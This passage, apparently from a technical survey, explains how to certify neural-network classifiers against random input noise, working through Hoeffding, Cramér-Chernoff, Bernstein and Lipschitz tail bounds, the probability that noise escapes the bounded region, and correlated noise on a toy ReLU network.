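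This can produce a false certificate. Suppose a verifier computes the toy network's lower function, 0.95 − 0.5·h2, for ε = 0.01 and then applies the Gaussian formula to noise with σ = 0.25. The function's mean is 7.6 standard deviations above zero, so the formula gives a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. The true probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly a billion times higher. The formula is correct for the linear function, but almost every noisy input is outside the region where that function bounds the margin.

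Weng and colleagues recognise the problem and limit the standard deviation to a third of the noise radius, citing the rule that 99.7% of a Gaussian distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean. But that figure applies to a single coordinate. The linear bounds need every coordinate to stay within the radius at once. For independent noise on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the probability of this is 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 0.12. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image it is about 0.0002. (The 99.7% would hold for the whole image if all the pixels moved together.)

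So at three standard deviations, about 88% of noisy MNIST images fall outside the region. The network may classify many or all of them correctly, but the proof does not cover them, and the Gaussian formula alone does not establish a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

Discarding every draw that leaves the region and drawing again would make the noise bounded and the theorem valid, but it would also change the probabilities. Only 12% of the MNIST draws stay in the region, so an event with probability 10⁻⁴ among all draws could have probability up to 10⁻⁴/0.12, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴, among the draws that are kept. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.4, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

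### Paying for the escapes

The repair is to add the probability of leaving the region. If B is the region where the linear bounds hold, every failure happens either inside B, where g_L must also be negative, or outside B. Therefore

P(g(X) < 0) ≤ P(g_L(X) < 0) + P(X is outside B).

With several rival classes, we need to count the second term only once if they all use the same region. The lower bound on the failure probability becomes P(g_U(X) < 0) minus the probability that X falls outside the region.

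In *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) proved a bound of this form in the same month that the PROVEN preprint appeared. They studied generative models, which turn random Gaussian numbers into outputs, so the noise is unbounded. Their bound is a Gaussian tail for a linear function plus the probability that the random numbers fall outside a box. Because the expression is differentiable, they tune the edges of the box and the linear bound together by gradient descent. A wider box makes it less likely that the numbers fall outside but loosens the linear bound, and the tuning balances these two effects.

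They tested it on a model that completes curves rising from 0 to 1, using a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. For short intervals along the curve, they computed limits that the model's prediction crosses with at most 1% probability. The limits rose along the curve, as expected. Wang and Tsiotras handle unbounded noise in a similar way, by choosing a region that contains the input with probability 1 − δ. The final bound must then include δ to be sound.

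For independent noise on 784 pixels, an escape probability of 10⁻⁴ requires a box that extends about 5.3 standard deviations on each side. For 3,072 values, the box must extend about 5.5, so the required width grows very slowly with the size of the image. At a fixed noise radius ε, the largest permitted standard deviation for 784 pixels is ε/5.3, about 43% smaller than the ε/3 permitted by the three-standard-deviation rule. At these widths, escapes alone use up the entire allowance of 10⁻⁴, so a real certificate needs a slightly wider box to leave part of the allowance for the linear function.

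The region can be an ellipsoid instead of a box, as in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019). For independent Gaussian noise with equal variances, the ellipsoid is a ball. Its squared radius, in units of σ², is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables. With 784 inputs, a ball of radius 30.7σ contains the noise with probability 0.9999.

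The region's shape makes a large difference in the toy network. A box that extends 5σ on each side includes the point where all 100 inputs are 5σ from zero in the most harmful directions, so h2 can reach 50σ, although its standard deviation is σ. Independent Gaussian noise almost never comes near such a corner. A ball with the same escape probability has radius 12.8σ, and h2 can reach at most 12.8σ inside it. The chord's offset is proportional to h2's range, so using the ball reduces the offset by a factor of about four.

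The table gives the largest σ at which each calculation puts the toy network's failure probability at no more than 10⁻⁴. The calculations that include the probability of escape allot half of the 10⁻⁴ to it.

| Calculation | Largest σ |
|---|---|
| Box extending 3σ, escapes ignored (not a proof) | 0.059 |
| Box extending 5σ, escapes counted | 0.037 |
| Ball of radius 12.8σ, escapes counted | 0.12 |
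| True limit | 0.28 |

Ignoring the noisy inputs that fall outside the box happens to give a true statement here, since 0.059 is below the true limit, but the argument is invalid because those inputs are 24% of the total. The box is sometimes better than the ball. For example, a neuron that depends on a single input has a range of ±5σ in the box and ±12.8σ in the ball.

Fazlyab and colleagues instead try to prove that the network is safe at every point of a confidence region, which contains the input with probability p. Such a proof implies that the network is safe with probability at least p. This method needs no calculation with the distribution inside the region, but it ignores that most of the noise is far from the worst point. When the region is a ball, the method certifies the toy network for σ up to 0.079, even if the smallest margin in the ball is computed exactly. Also applying the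 Gaussian formula inside the ball raises the limit to 0.12.

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

All these calculations assume a known noise distribution, which people rarely have in practice. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies of probabilistic robustness fix the distribution in advance, usually as Gaussian or uniform, and expect assessors to choose a suitable one from evidence about the application. They consider this often infeasible.

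The theorem is still correct despite this objection, but the certificate is less useful. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) warn in *Make Sure You're Unsure* that an inaccurate model of the uncertainty can lead people to overestimate a system's reliability, with potentially catastrophic results. In the correlated-noise example, someone could measure the noise on every pixel perfectly and still underestimate σ_L by a factor of ten by wrongly assuming that the noise is independent across pixels.

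One response is to prove a bound for a whole class of distributions. PROVEN already does this for independent, bounded noise that is symmetric around the nominal input, because Hoeffding's inequality uses the mean and limits of each input's noise but not the shape of the distribution within those limits.

Berrada and colleagues go further with a method designed for such classes. They consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across inputs, stays within ±ε, and has sub-Gaussian tails, meaning roughly that large values are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution of a stated width. They tested the method on a detector for images unlike its training data, built on a digit classifier with 9,972 neurons. They proved a lower bound on the detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks an unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a familiar one. Using only the ±ε range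 of the noise, the bound was 5.4%. Adding the mean raised it to 5.6%, and adding the condition on the tails raised it to 23.2%, which is still weak because random guessing achieves 50%.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) requires even less information about the noise, only its mean and covariance. The method covers every distribution with that mean and covariance, including heavy-tailed ones, in which extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian. It requires the average over the worst fraction p of outcomes to be safe, which implies a failure probability of at most p. The method also handles correlated noise if the correlations have been measured, because they are part of the covariance.

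A guarantee that uses only the mean and covariance of the noise requires a much more demanding condition than one that assumes Gaussian noise. For a linear function and an allowed failure probability p, the function's mean has to be √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above zero. At p = 10⁻⁴ this is about 100 standard deviations, compared with 3.72 for Gaussian noise. Confidence regions grow similarly. Fazlyab and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a squared radius of n/p for n inputs and confidence 1 − p. For 784 inputs and p = 10⁻⁴, the radius is 2,800σ, about 90 times the Gaussian value. At failure probabilities this small, such a guarantee is therefore likely to be too weak to use on an image network.

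Wang and colleagues define non-parametric probabilistic robustness as the probability of a correct answer under the least favourable noise distribution in a chosen set, where all the distributions are confined to the same radius. They prove that this probability always lies between worst-case robustness and the robustness under any single distribution in the set. If the set contains every distribution within that radius, this probability equals worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on a single harmful input. Any guarantee stronger than the worst case therefore has to exclude some distributions.

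To estimate this minimum, they train a small network to generate noise that makes the classifier fail as often as possible. They sample the noise at low resolution from a mixture of a few Gaussian distributions, then enlarge it to the size of the image and fit it within the allowed radius. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 16/255, the classifier's answer stayed correct on 76.3% of the noisy images, compared with 97.2% under uniform noise and 95.3% under Gaussian noise.

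These figures come from sampling and from a search that may miss worse distributions, so they are not certificates. The results show that the search does miss some. At the same radius, accuracy was 84.2% under image-dependent noise and 73.3% under image-independent noise. But image-dependent noise should be at least as harmful, since the generator can ignore the image, so the true minimum accuracy under image-dependent noise must be at least about 11 percentage points below the estimate.

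## Bounding the tail: Hoeffding and Cramér-Chernoff

When the noise on hundreds of pixels is independent and bounded, a verifier can use a tail inequality to upper-bound the probability that the lower function g_L is negative.

Let μ be the value of g_L at the nominal input, a_i its coefficient on input i, and Z_i the noise on that input. Then

g_L(X) = μ − S, where S = −(a₁Z₁ + a₂Z₂ + … + a_nZ_n).

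S is the total amount by which the noise reduces the lower function. Its mean is zero if every Z_i has mean zero. The lower function is negative exactly when S exceeds μ, so we need to know the probability that a sum of many small random terms gets that far above its mean.

### From an average to a tail

The starting point is Markov's inequality. If a random quantity Y is never negative, then

P(Y ≥ t) ≤ E[Y]/t for every t > 0,

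where E[Y] is the average of Y. The outcomes with Y ≥ t contribute at least t × P(Y ≥ t) to the average, and the other outcomes cannot reduce it. For example, if a town's average income is $50,000 and nobody's income is negative, at most a tenth of its residents can have incomes of $500,000 or more.

S can be negative, so we have to transform it before using Markov's inequality. Squaring it gives Chebyshev's inequality, P(|S| ≥ t) ≤ Var(S)/t², which again requires μ to be about 100 standard deviations above zero for a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

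The Cramér-Chernoff method uses an exponential instead of a square. Wellner (2018), in *The Cramér-Chernoff Method*, sets out the derivation in three steps. First, for any λ > 0, S ≥ t exactly when exp(λS) ≥ exp(λt). The exponential is never negative, so Markov's inequality gives

P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt) · E[exp(λS)].

The average on the right, as a function of λ, is called the moment generating function of S.

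The second step uses independence. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Therefore

E[exp(λS)] = E[exp(−λa₁Z₁)] × E[exp(−λa₂Z₂)] × … × E[exp(−λa_nZ_n)].

Factoring the exponential splits a problem about hundreds of noisy inputs into a separate problem for each input. Powers of S can sometimes give a tighter bound than exponentials, but they do not factor this way.

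The third step is to choose λ. The bound holds for every positive λ, so we can use whichever value makes it smallest. The best λ lies between values near zero, where both factors are close to 1 and the bound is nearly useless, and very large values, where rare extremes of S dominate the average.

The exact tail probability is known for Gaussian noise, so it can be used to measure how loose the Cramér-Chernoff bound is. If S is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, its moment generating function is exp(λ²σ²/2). The best choice of λ is t/σ², which gives the bound exp(−t²/(2σ²)). At t = 4.29σ the bound is 10⁻⁴, eleven times the true probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁶. Because a Gaussian tail falls so quickly, a small increase in distance makes up for this factor. To guarantee a probability of at most 10⁻⁴, μ must be 3.72 standard deviations above zero by the exact calculation and 4.29 by the Cramér-Chernoff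 bound, which is 15% more.

Herman Chernoff published the bound in 1952 and credited it to Herman Rubin. Harald Cramér had published a nearly identical idea in 1938.

### Hoeffding's inequality

To apply the method to noise on an image, we need a limit on E[exp(λaZ)] for a single input. Two-valued noise, which is +ε or −ε with equal probability, is a convenient first case. The average is

½exp(λaε) + ½exp(−λaε) = cosh(λaε) ≤ exp(λ²a²ε²/2).

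The inequality follows from comparing the power series of the two sides term by term. With v = λaε, the k-th term is v²ᵏ/(2k)! on the left and v²ᵏ/(2ᵏk!) on the right. Each term on the left is at most the corresponding term on the right because (2k)! ≥ 2ᵏk!.

Multiplying these limits over all the inputs gives E[exp(λS)] ≤ exp(λ²ε²‖A_L‖₂²/2), where ‖A_L‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the coefficients, the square root of the sum of their squares. The best λ is t/(ε²‖A_L‖₂²), and the result is

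P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2ε²‖A_L‖₂²)).

The same bound holds for any independent noise that has mean zero and stays within ±ε. The exponential function is convex, so it lies below its chord on the interval from −ε to ε, just as a ReLU does. Since the chord is a straight line, its average over mean-zero noise equals its height at zero, cosh(λaε). The moment generating function is therefore largest for noise that equals ±ε with equal probability. Wassily Hoeffding proved the general form of this inequality in 1963.

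Setting t = μ gives the bound that Weng and colleagues use in PROVEN:

failure probability ≤ exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖A_L‖₂²)), if μ > 0.

If μ is zero or negative, the bound is 1, so it certifies nothing. The verifier already has the coefficients from the worst-case calculation, so evaluating this formula takes almost no extra time. Finding the largest certifiable radius takes a few more binary searches over ε.

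For the toy network at ε = 0.12, the worst-case certificate fails because a harmful input exists. With slope 0 for the lower lines, μ = 1 − 5 × 0.12 = 0.4. The coefficients are ±0.05 on 100 inputs, so ‖A_L‖₂ = 0.5 and ε‖A_L‖₂ = 0.06. The exponent is 0.4²/(2 × 0.06²) = 22.2, so the failure probability is at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Weng and colleagues also state a corresponding bound for the upper function. If its value μ_U at the nominal input is negative, the margin is positive with probability at most exp(−μ_U²/(2ε²‖A_U‖₂²)). This bound never applies to an image that the network classifies correctly, because the margin is then positive at the nominal input and the upper function is at least as large, so μ_U is positive too. A lower bound on the failure probability requires a lower bound on the probability that S is large, and Hoeffding's inequality gives only an upper bound.

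### How much this improves on the worst case

The worst-case certificate requires μ > ε‖A_L‖₁, where ‖A_L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If δ is the allowed failure probability, rearranging Hoeffding's bound gives the condition

μ ≥ ε‖A_L‖₂ · √(2 ln(1/δ)).

At δ = 10⁻⁴, the factor √(2 ln(1/δ)) is 4.29, so the verifier subtracts 4.29ε‖A_L‖₂ from μ instead of ε‖A_L‖₁. The factor grows slowly as δ shrinks, from 3.03 at δ = 10⁻² to 5.26 at 10⁻⁶ and 6.07 at 10⁻⁸. Dividing δ = 10⁻⁴ equally among nine rival classes raises the factor from 4.29 to 4.78.

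The improvement depends on how evenly the coefficients are spread. The ratio of ‖A_L‖₁ to ‖A_L‖₂ is largest, at √n, when all n coefficients have the same magnitude. The deduction can therefore shrink by a factor of at most √n/4.29, which is 6.5 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 12.9 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

The certified radius can't grow by more than this factor either. Suppose Hoeffding's inequality certifies a radius ε. The lower function used at ε is still valid at any smaller radius, and at 4.29ε/√n it meets the worst-case condition (apart from a possible tie at exactly zero). The gain is usually smaller, because μ also falls as the radius grows. In the toy network with slope 0, the deduction shrinks from 5ε to 2.15ε, a factor of 2.33. But μ = 1 − 5ε, so the certified radius rises only from 0.1 to 0.140.

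When a few coefficients dominate, Hoeffding's inequality can give a looser bound than the worst case. If only one coefficient is nonzero, the two norms are equal, and at δ = 10⁻⁴ the inequality subtracts 4.29 times the largest change the noise can cause. The squared ratio (‖A_L‖₁/‖A_L‖₂)² acts as an effective number of inputs, equal to n when all the coefficients have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. At this δ, Hoeffding's inequality improves on the worst case only if the effective number of inputs is above 18.4.

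Both conditions are valid, so a verifier can compute both deductions and use the smaller one. It can also combine them by using the worst-case deduction for the few largest coefficients and Hoeffding's for the rest. Suppose one coefficient is 1 and a hundred others are each 0.05. The worst-case deduction is 6ε and Hoeffding's is 4.80ε. Combining them gives ε for the large coefficient plus 2.15ε for the others, a total of 3.15ε.

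### Slopes that tie in the worst case

For every lower slope α on the toy network's first neuron, μ = 1 − 5ε and the coefficient vector has squared length α² + ¼. The table shows the certified radii for three slopes. The radii in the last two columns allow a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and those in the final column come from a stronger inequality that holds for uniform noise.

| Slope α | ‖A_L‖₁ | ‖A_L‖₂ | Worst case | Hoeffding | Uniform noise |
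|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.160 |
| ½ (Fast-Lin) | 5 | 0.71 | 0.100 | 0.124 | 0.148 |
| 1 (CROWN) | 10 | 1.12 | 0.067 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

Slopes 0 and ½ are equally good in the worst case, but slope 0 spreads the weight over all 100 inputs. This makes the squared length half as large as with slope ½, which doubles the exponent in Hoeffding's bound. At the radius where slope ½ certifies a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, slope 0 certifies 10⁻⁸.

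A verifier that tunes its slopes for the worst case has no reason to find the better one, and α-CROWN stops at ½. For random noise, the natural quantity to maximize is

μ − ε‖A_L‖₂ · √(2 ln(1/δ)).

This also has a gradient with respect to the slopes, so the same tuning procedure would work. In the toy network, the tuning would continue past ½ to 0.

In a larger network, changing a slope can also change μ, so the smallest coefficients aren't always best. A slope that shortens A_L is worth choosing only if it reduces the deduction by more than it reduces μ.

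### Using the shape of the noise

If we know more about the noise than its mean and limits, we can often replace ε² in Hoeffding's bound with a smaller number. Mean-zero noise Z is called sub-Gaussian with proxy variance s² if

E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for every λ.

The right-hand side is the moment generating function of a Gaussian with variance s². The rest of the Cramér-Chernoff derivation is unchanged, and the failure bound becomes exp(−μ²/(2s²‖A_L‖₂²)). Hoeffding's argument shows that any mean-zero noise within ±ε is sub-Gaussian with s² = ε².

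*On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen, 2019) explains that the proxy variance can never be smaller than the true variance. For λ close to zero, the left-hand side is approximately 1 + λ²Var(Z)/2 and the right-hand side is approximately 1 + λ²s²/2, so an s² smaller than Var(Z) would violate the inequality. Two-valued noise has variance ε², so Hoeffding's constant is already the best possible for it.

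Uniform noise has variance ε²/3, and Arbel and colleagues prove that its proxy variance can also be ε²/3. The power series of its moment generating function has terms (λε)²ᵏ/(2k+1)!, and that of a Gaussian with the same variance has terms (λε)²ᵏ/(6ᵏk!). The uniform terms are never larger than the Gaussian ones, because (2k+1)! ≥ 6ᵏk!. The deduction at δ = 10⁻⁴ therefore falls from 4.29ε‖A_L‖₂ to 2.48ε‖A_L‖₂. In the toy network with slope 0, the certified radius rises from 0.140 to 0.160.

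Arbel and colleagues prove the same property for symmetric triangular noise, whose variance is ε²/6. The sum of two independent uniform errors of equal size has this distribution. In the toy network, this noise allows a radius of 0.170.

Pixel values in real images usually change in whole steps. Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, prove that noise spread equally over any number of evenly spaced values also has a proxy variance equal to its variance. For example, if noise shifts a pixel by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 brightness levels with equal probability, then ε = 2 and the proxy variance is ε²/2 = 2.

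We can't always use the variance as the proxy variance, even when the distribution is symmetric. Suppose the noise is ±ε with total probability η and zero otherwise. Its variance is ηε², but Arbel and colleagues show that the proxy variance must be larger whenever η is below ⅓. At η = 0.01, a numerical calculation gives a smallest proxy variance of about 0.094ε², more than nine times the variance, because large values are rare but much more common than under a Gaussian with the same variance. Atouani and colleagues analyse three-valued noise in detail and provide a Python package that computes the best constants for many distributions. If the noise distribution has no known formula, we can estimate its moment generating function from samples, but the certificate then holds only with some statistical confidence.

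A better tail inequality would increase the certified radius only slightly in these examples. For the toy network's slope-0 lower function, an exact count of the outcomes under two-valued noise certifies a radius of 0.147, compared with Hoeffding's 0.140. For uniform noise, the exact distribution would allow about 0.165, compared with 0.160. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved Hoeffding's inequalities until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added factors missing from two of the bounds. These factors multiply the exponential, so they change the certified radius only slightly. No tail inequality can certify a radius of 0.2 with the slope-0 function, because μ = 1 − 5ε reaches zero there.

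### Rare but large noise

Bernstein's inequality is useful when the variance is much smaller than the limits of the noise would suggest. It uses two numbers: v, the variance of S, and b, the largest value that any single term of S can take. In the form that Wellner derives,

P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2(v + bt/3))).

For small t, v dominates the denominator and the bound is close to the Gaussian one. For large t, the term bt/3 takes over and the bound falls more slowly, because a few large terms could produce the whole deviation. Bennett's inequality uses the same two numbers and is slightly tighter:

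P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(v/b²) · H(bt/v)), where H(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

Both inequalities come from the Cramér-Chernoff method, but they use different upper bounds on each term's moment generating function. For Bennett's inequality, the bound comes from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events.

For example, to model faulty pixels, suppose each input of the toy network independently stays unchanged with probability 99% and otherwise moves by +ε or −ε. On average, one of the hundred inputs changes. With slope 0, v = 0.0025ε² and b = 0.05ε. Bernstein's inequality certifies a radius of 0.185 and Bennett's 0.187, while Hoeffding's certifies only 0.140 because it doesn't account for how rarely the noise occurs. Even the best proxy variance for this distribution gives only 0.177.

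The table compares the options for the slope-0 function at δ = 10⁻⁴.

| What is known about the noise on each input | Inequality | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Mean zero, within ±ε | Hoeffding | 0.140 |
| Also, variance at most ε²/3 | Bernstein | 0.156 |
| Uniform on [−ε, ε] | Sub-Gaussian, ε²/3 | 0.160 |
| Symmetric triangular on [−ε, ε] | Sub-Gaussian, ε²/6 | 0.170 |
| Zero 99% of the time, otherwise ±ε | Bennett | 0.187 |

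Bernstein's inequality gives a weaker bound than Hoeffding's for two-valued noise, because v then equals ε²‖A_L‖₂², the same quantity as in Hoeffding's inequality, and Bernstein's adds the term bt/3. Bernstein's inequality also does poorly when one coefficient is much larger than the rest, since that coefficient determines b.

### Noise that isn't symmetric

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need the noise to be symmetric. Weng and colleagues state their bound for noise that is symmetric around the nominal input and list non-symmetric noise as future work, but their proof uses symmetry only to exchange one tail of the sum for the other. We can make that exchange without symmetry by reversing the sign of every term, which leaves the means at zero and the widths of the ranges unchanged.

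The general inequality uses these widths. If the noise on input i has mean zero and stays in an interval of width w_i, then

P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (a₁²w₁² + … + a_n²w_n²)).

Setting every width to 2ε gives PROVEN's bound. Asymmetric noise can have a narrower range, which gives a better bound. For example, noise that is +ε a quarter of the time and −ε/3 otherwise has mean zero and width 4ε/3. The deduction is then a third smaller than for symmetric noise that uses the full range, and the toy network's certified radius with slope 0 rises to 0.156.

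Noise with a nonzero mean changes where the verifier has to evaluate μ. For example, a camera that rounds brightness values down instead of to the nearest level always makes the image darker. If the loss is uniform between zero and one level, its mean is half a level, so the verifier has to evaluate μ at the average noisy input, which is half a level darker than the original. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with a width of one level. The linear bounds must also cover every input that the rounding can produce.

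### Noise that isn't independent

The result of Weng and colleagues does not extend in general to correlated noise whose weighted sum is symmetric, although they remark that it does. Suppose one fair coin determines all the noise in the toy network. Heads raises the first 50 inputs by ε and lowers the last 50 by ε, and tails does the opposite. Each input's noise is symmetric and within ±ε, and the weighted sum is also symmetric. At ε = 0.12, heads gives h1 = 0, h2 = 1.2 and a margin of −0.2, so the network fails half the time. Hoeffding's formula with slope 0 would give an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the failure probability.

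The derivation fails at its second step, which needs the average of the product to factor into a product of averages. Symmetry does not fix this. If all the terms of S move together, S equals its maximum, ε‖A_L‖₁, half the time, so no deduction smaller than the worst-case one is valid for any δ below one half.

Uncorrelated inputs aren't enough either. Seven fair coin flips, each counted as +1 or −1, generate 127 random signs, one for each nonempty group of flips, by multiplying the values in the group. Any two of these signs are independent, and therefore uncorrelated. But all 127 are +1 whenever all seven flips are +1, which has probability 1/128. Hoeffding's formula would give an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ for this probability.

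The bound for independent noise also holds for some kinds of dependent noise. Suppose we go through the pixels in a fixed order, and the size of each pixel's noise can depend on the noise at earlier pixels, but its mean given that earlier noise is always zero. The proof then removes one factor at a time, starting from the last pixel. Whatever the earlier noise was, the average of the last factor is at most exp(λ²a_n²ε²/2), and the same argument applies to each pixel before it. This result is called the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality.

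Negative dependence, in which a high value on one input makes high values on others less likely, can also be harmless. Weng and colleagues mention that their results may extend to some forms of it. However, the terms of S must be negatively dependent, and each term includes a coefficient. When two inputs always move in opposite directions, their contributions offset each other if their coefficients have the same sign and add up if the signs differ. The lower function of an image classifier normally has coefficients of both signs, so negative dependence between the pixels does not guarantee negative dependence between the terms.

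When the dependence is positive but has a known structure, the verifier can often adjust the bound. Suppose the inputs form groups that are independent of one another, with arbitrary dependence inside each group. Each group's total contribution is then a single random term whose absolute value is at most ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients in the group. Hoeffding's inequality applies to these totals if each has mean zero. Grouping the three colour values of each pixel increases the deduction by a factor of at most √3. In the toy network with slope 0, splitting each half of the inputs into pairs gives a certified radius of 0.124, and groups of five give 0.102. With groups of ten, only ten independent terms remain, and the worst-case certificate is better.

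Noise can also come from independent sources through a known linear process. For example, an image filter may blur independent sensor noise, so that neighbouring pixels share some errors. If the input noise is M·U, where M is a known matrix and the entries of U are independent with mean zero and limits ±r, then the lower function is also linear in U, with coefficients A_L·M. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with r‖A_L·M‖₂ in place of ε‖A_L‖₂, as long as M·U stays within the region where the linear bounds hold.

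Dependence also arises inside the network, even when the input noise is independent. Two neurons that share input pixels have correlated pre-activations, which is a problem for any method that carries tail bounds from layer to layer. PROVEN avoids this by writing its output bounds as linear functions of the input before applying the inequality.

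## Following the noise through the layers instead

Several white-box methods use a network's weights without enclosing its output between linear functions. Some bound how far noise can move the output, and others track how the noise distribution changes from layer to layer. On the toy network, g = 1 + max(0, h1) − max(0, h2), one of them certifies the network against more noise than linear bounds do, but it is much harder to apply to deep networks.

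### How far the output strays from its nominal value

*Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Feed-forward Neural Networks* (Couellan, 2021) bounds the probability that noise moves a network's output from its nominal value by more than a chosen threshold. The bound comes from the Cramér-Chernoff method and uses the network's local variation instead of linear functions. This variation, which is how sharply the output changes with the input, is estimated at the training points. An earlier version, *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Deep Neural Networks*, covers dense networks and tests the bound on three regression datasets. Both papers report that the bound estimates the observed robustness very well.

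Even an accurate estimate of the margin's local variation can be slightly too low, so it can't serve as a certificate. In the toy network, the slope of the margin is 0 where both neurons are off, 1 where one is on and √2 where both are on. Suppose we use the simplest estimate, the slope at a single training point, and both neurons happen to be off there. The estimate is 0, which implies that noise never changes the margin. But under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 on each input, the classifier fails about 1.4% of the time. Taking the largest slope over many training points makes such an error less likely, but doesn't bound the slope at inputs between them.

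Couellan also uses the condition derived from the bound to regularize training. An estimate is enough for this because a sound verifier can check the finished network. But if training reduces the variation at the same points where the method measures it, the estimates will probably become too optimistic about other inputs.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2022) raise a different objection in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*. They write that such limits on the output "do not immediately translate into a meaningful certificate of robustness", because knowing roughly where the output lies is different from knowing that it is safe. In their experiments, they certified networks in cases where even an optimal estimate of the output's location was insufficient.

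In the toy network, the correct class scores 1 + max(0, h1) and the rival scores max(0, h2), so the scores are (1, 0) without noise. The nearest output with equal scores is 0.71 away, so a limit on the distance moved rules out a wrong answer only if it is below 0.71. But this distance also includes harmless changes that raise the correct score. Even if we knew the distribution of the distance exactly, we could guarantee a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ only up to σ = 0.175, while the true limit is about 0.28. We can avoid this loss by treating the margin as the network's output and counting only decreases.

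### A tail bound from the steepest slope

To turn local variation into a proof, we need an upper limit on the slope that holds everywhere. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance. If the noise on each input is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then

P(g(X) ≤ E[g(X)] − t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²σ²)).

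This is the Cramér-Chernoff bound for a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation Lσ. It holds however nonlinear g is, and the number of inputs does not appear in it. It also requires no bounded region, so there is no escape probability to add.

In the toy network, L = √2. The mean margin is 1 because h1 and h2 have the same distribution, so the two ReLU terms cancel on average. Setting t = 1 bounds the failure probability by exp(−1/(4σ²)), which is 10⁻⁴ at σ = 0.165. Linear bounds on a ball certified only σ = 0.12 after counting the probability that the noise leaves the ball.

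The inequality also covers uniform noise, because we can produce a uniform variable on [−ε, ε] by applying a smooth function to a standard Gaussian variable. The function's slope is at most 0.80ε, so the bound holds with 0.80ε in place of σ. This certifies ε = 0.206 for the toy network. Linear bounds with slope 0 can't certify even ε = 0.2 because of the chord's offset, which the Lipschitz argument avoids. The table compares the limits at a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

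| Noise on each input | Linear bounds | Lipschitz bound | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, largest σ | 0.12 | 0.165 | 0.28 |
| Uniform, largest ε | 0.160 | 0.206 | 0.49 |

A related result, McDiarmid's inequality, applies to bounded noise of unknown shape. It requires independent inputs and a limit c_i on how much the margin can change when only input i changes. The failure bound is exp(−2t²/(c₁² + … + c_n²)), where t is again the mean margin. In the toy network, c_i is 0.2ε for each of the first 50 inputs and 0.4ε for each of the last 50. If the noise is also symmetric, the mean margin is still 1 and the certified radius is 0.147, slightly above the 0.140 from Hoeffding's inequality.

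### Finding the mean

All these bounds are centred on the mean margin, which can be lower than the nominal one. For example, if the margin were 1 − max(0, h2), its nominal value would be 1 but its mean would be 1 − 0.40σ. For a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian noise, we can calculate the mean exactly. Each pre-activation is Gaussian, with some mean m and standard deviation s, and the average output of its ReLU is

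mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s),

where Φ and φ are the standard Gaussian distribution function and density. The mean margin is the weighted sum of these averages plus a constant, even if the neurons are correlated. The formula does not apply to deeper layers, where the pre-activations are no longer Gaussian.

The Lipschitz constant also gives a lower bound on the mean margin. For n inputs, the average length of the noise is at most σ√n, so the mean margin is at least g(x₀) − Lσ√n, where x₀ is the nominal input. But this bound reintroduces the dependence on the number of inputs. In the toy network, using it reduces the certified σ from 0.165 to 0.049.

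Sampling gives a much tighter bound on the mean, but the bound holds with high confidence rather than certainty. The inequality also applies to an average of samples, so 100 samples bound the mean to within 0.43Lσ with 99.99% confidence. Allowing for this error raises the required mean margin from 4.29Lσ to 4.72Lσ and lowers the certified σ for the toy network only to 0.150.

With several rival classes, we can apply the inequality to the smallest margin. *REALM* (2026) does this for a model that picks the class with the highest linear score. The smallest margin has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the largest of the individual constants, so a single bound covers every rival. However, the mean of the smallest margin is lower than the smallest of the means. For nine rivals with linear margins, the standard limit on this difference is 2.10Lσ, so the combined bound requires a nominal margin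 of at least 6.39Lσ. Bounding each rival separately and adding the probabilities requires only 4.78Lσ. The combined bound is better only if we can show that the difference is below about 0.49Lσ, which can happen when the same noise shrinks all the margins together.

### Why products of layer norms are too large

The usual way to bound L is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The toy network's first layer has spectral norm 1 and its output weights have length √2, so the product is √2, which happens to equal the true constant.

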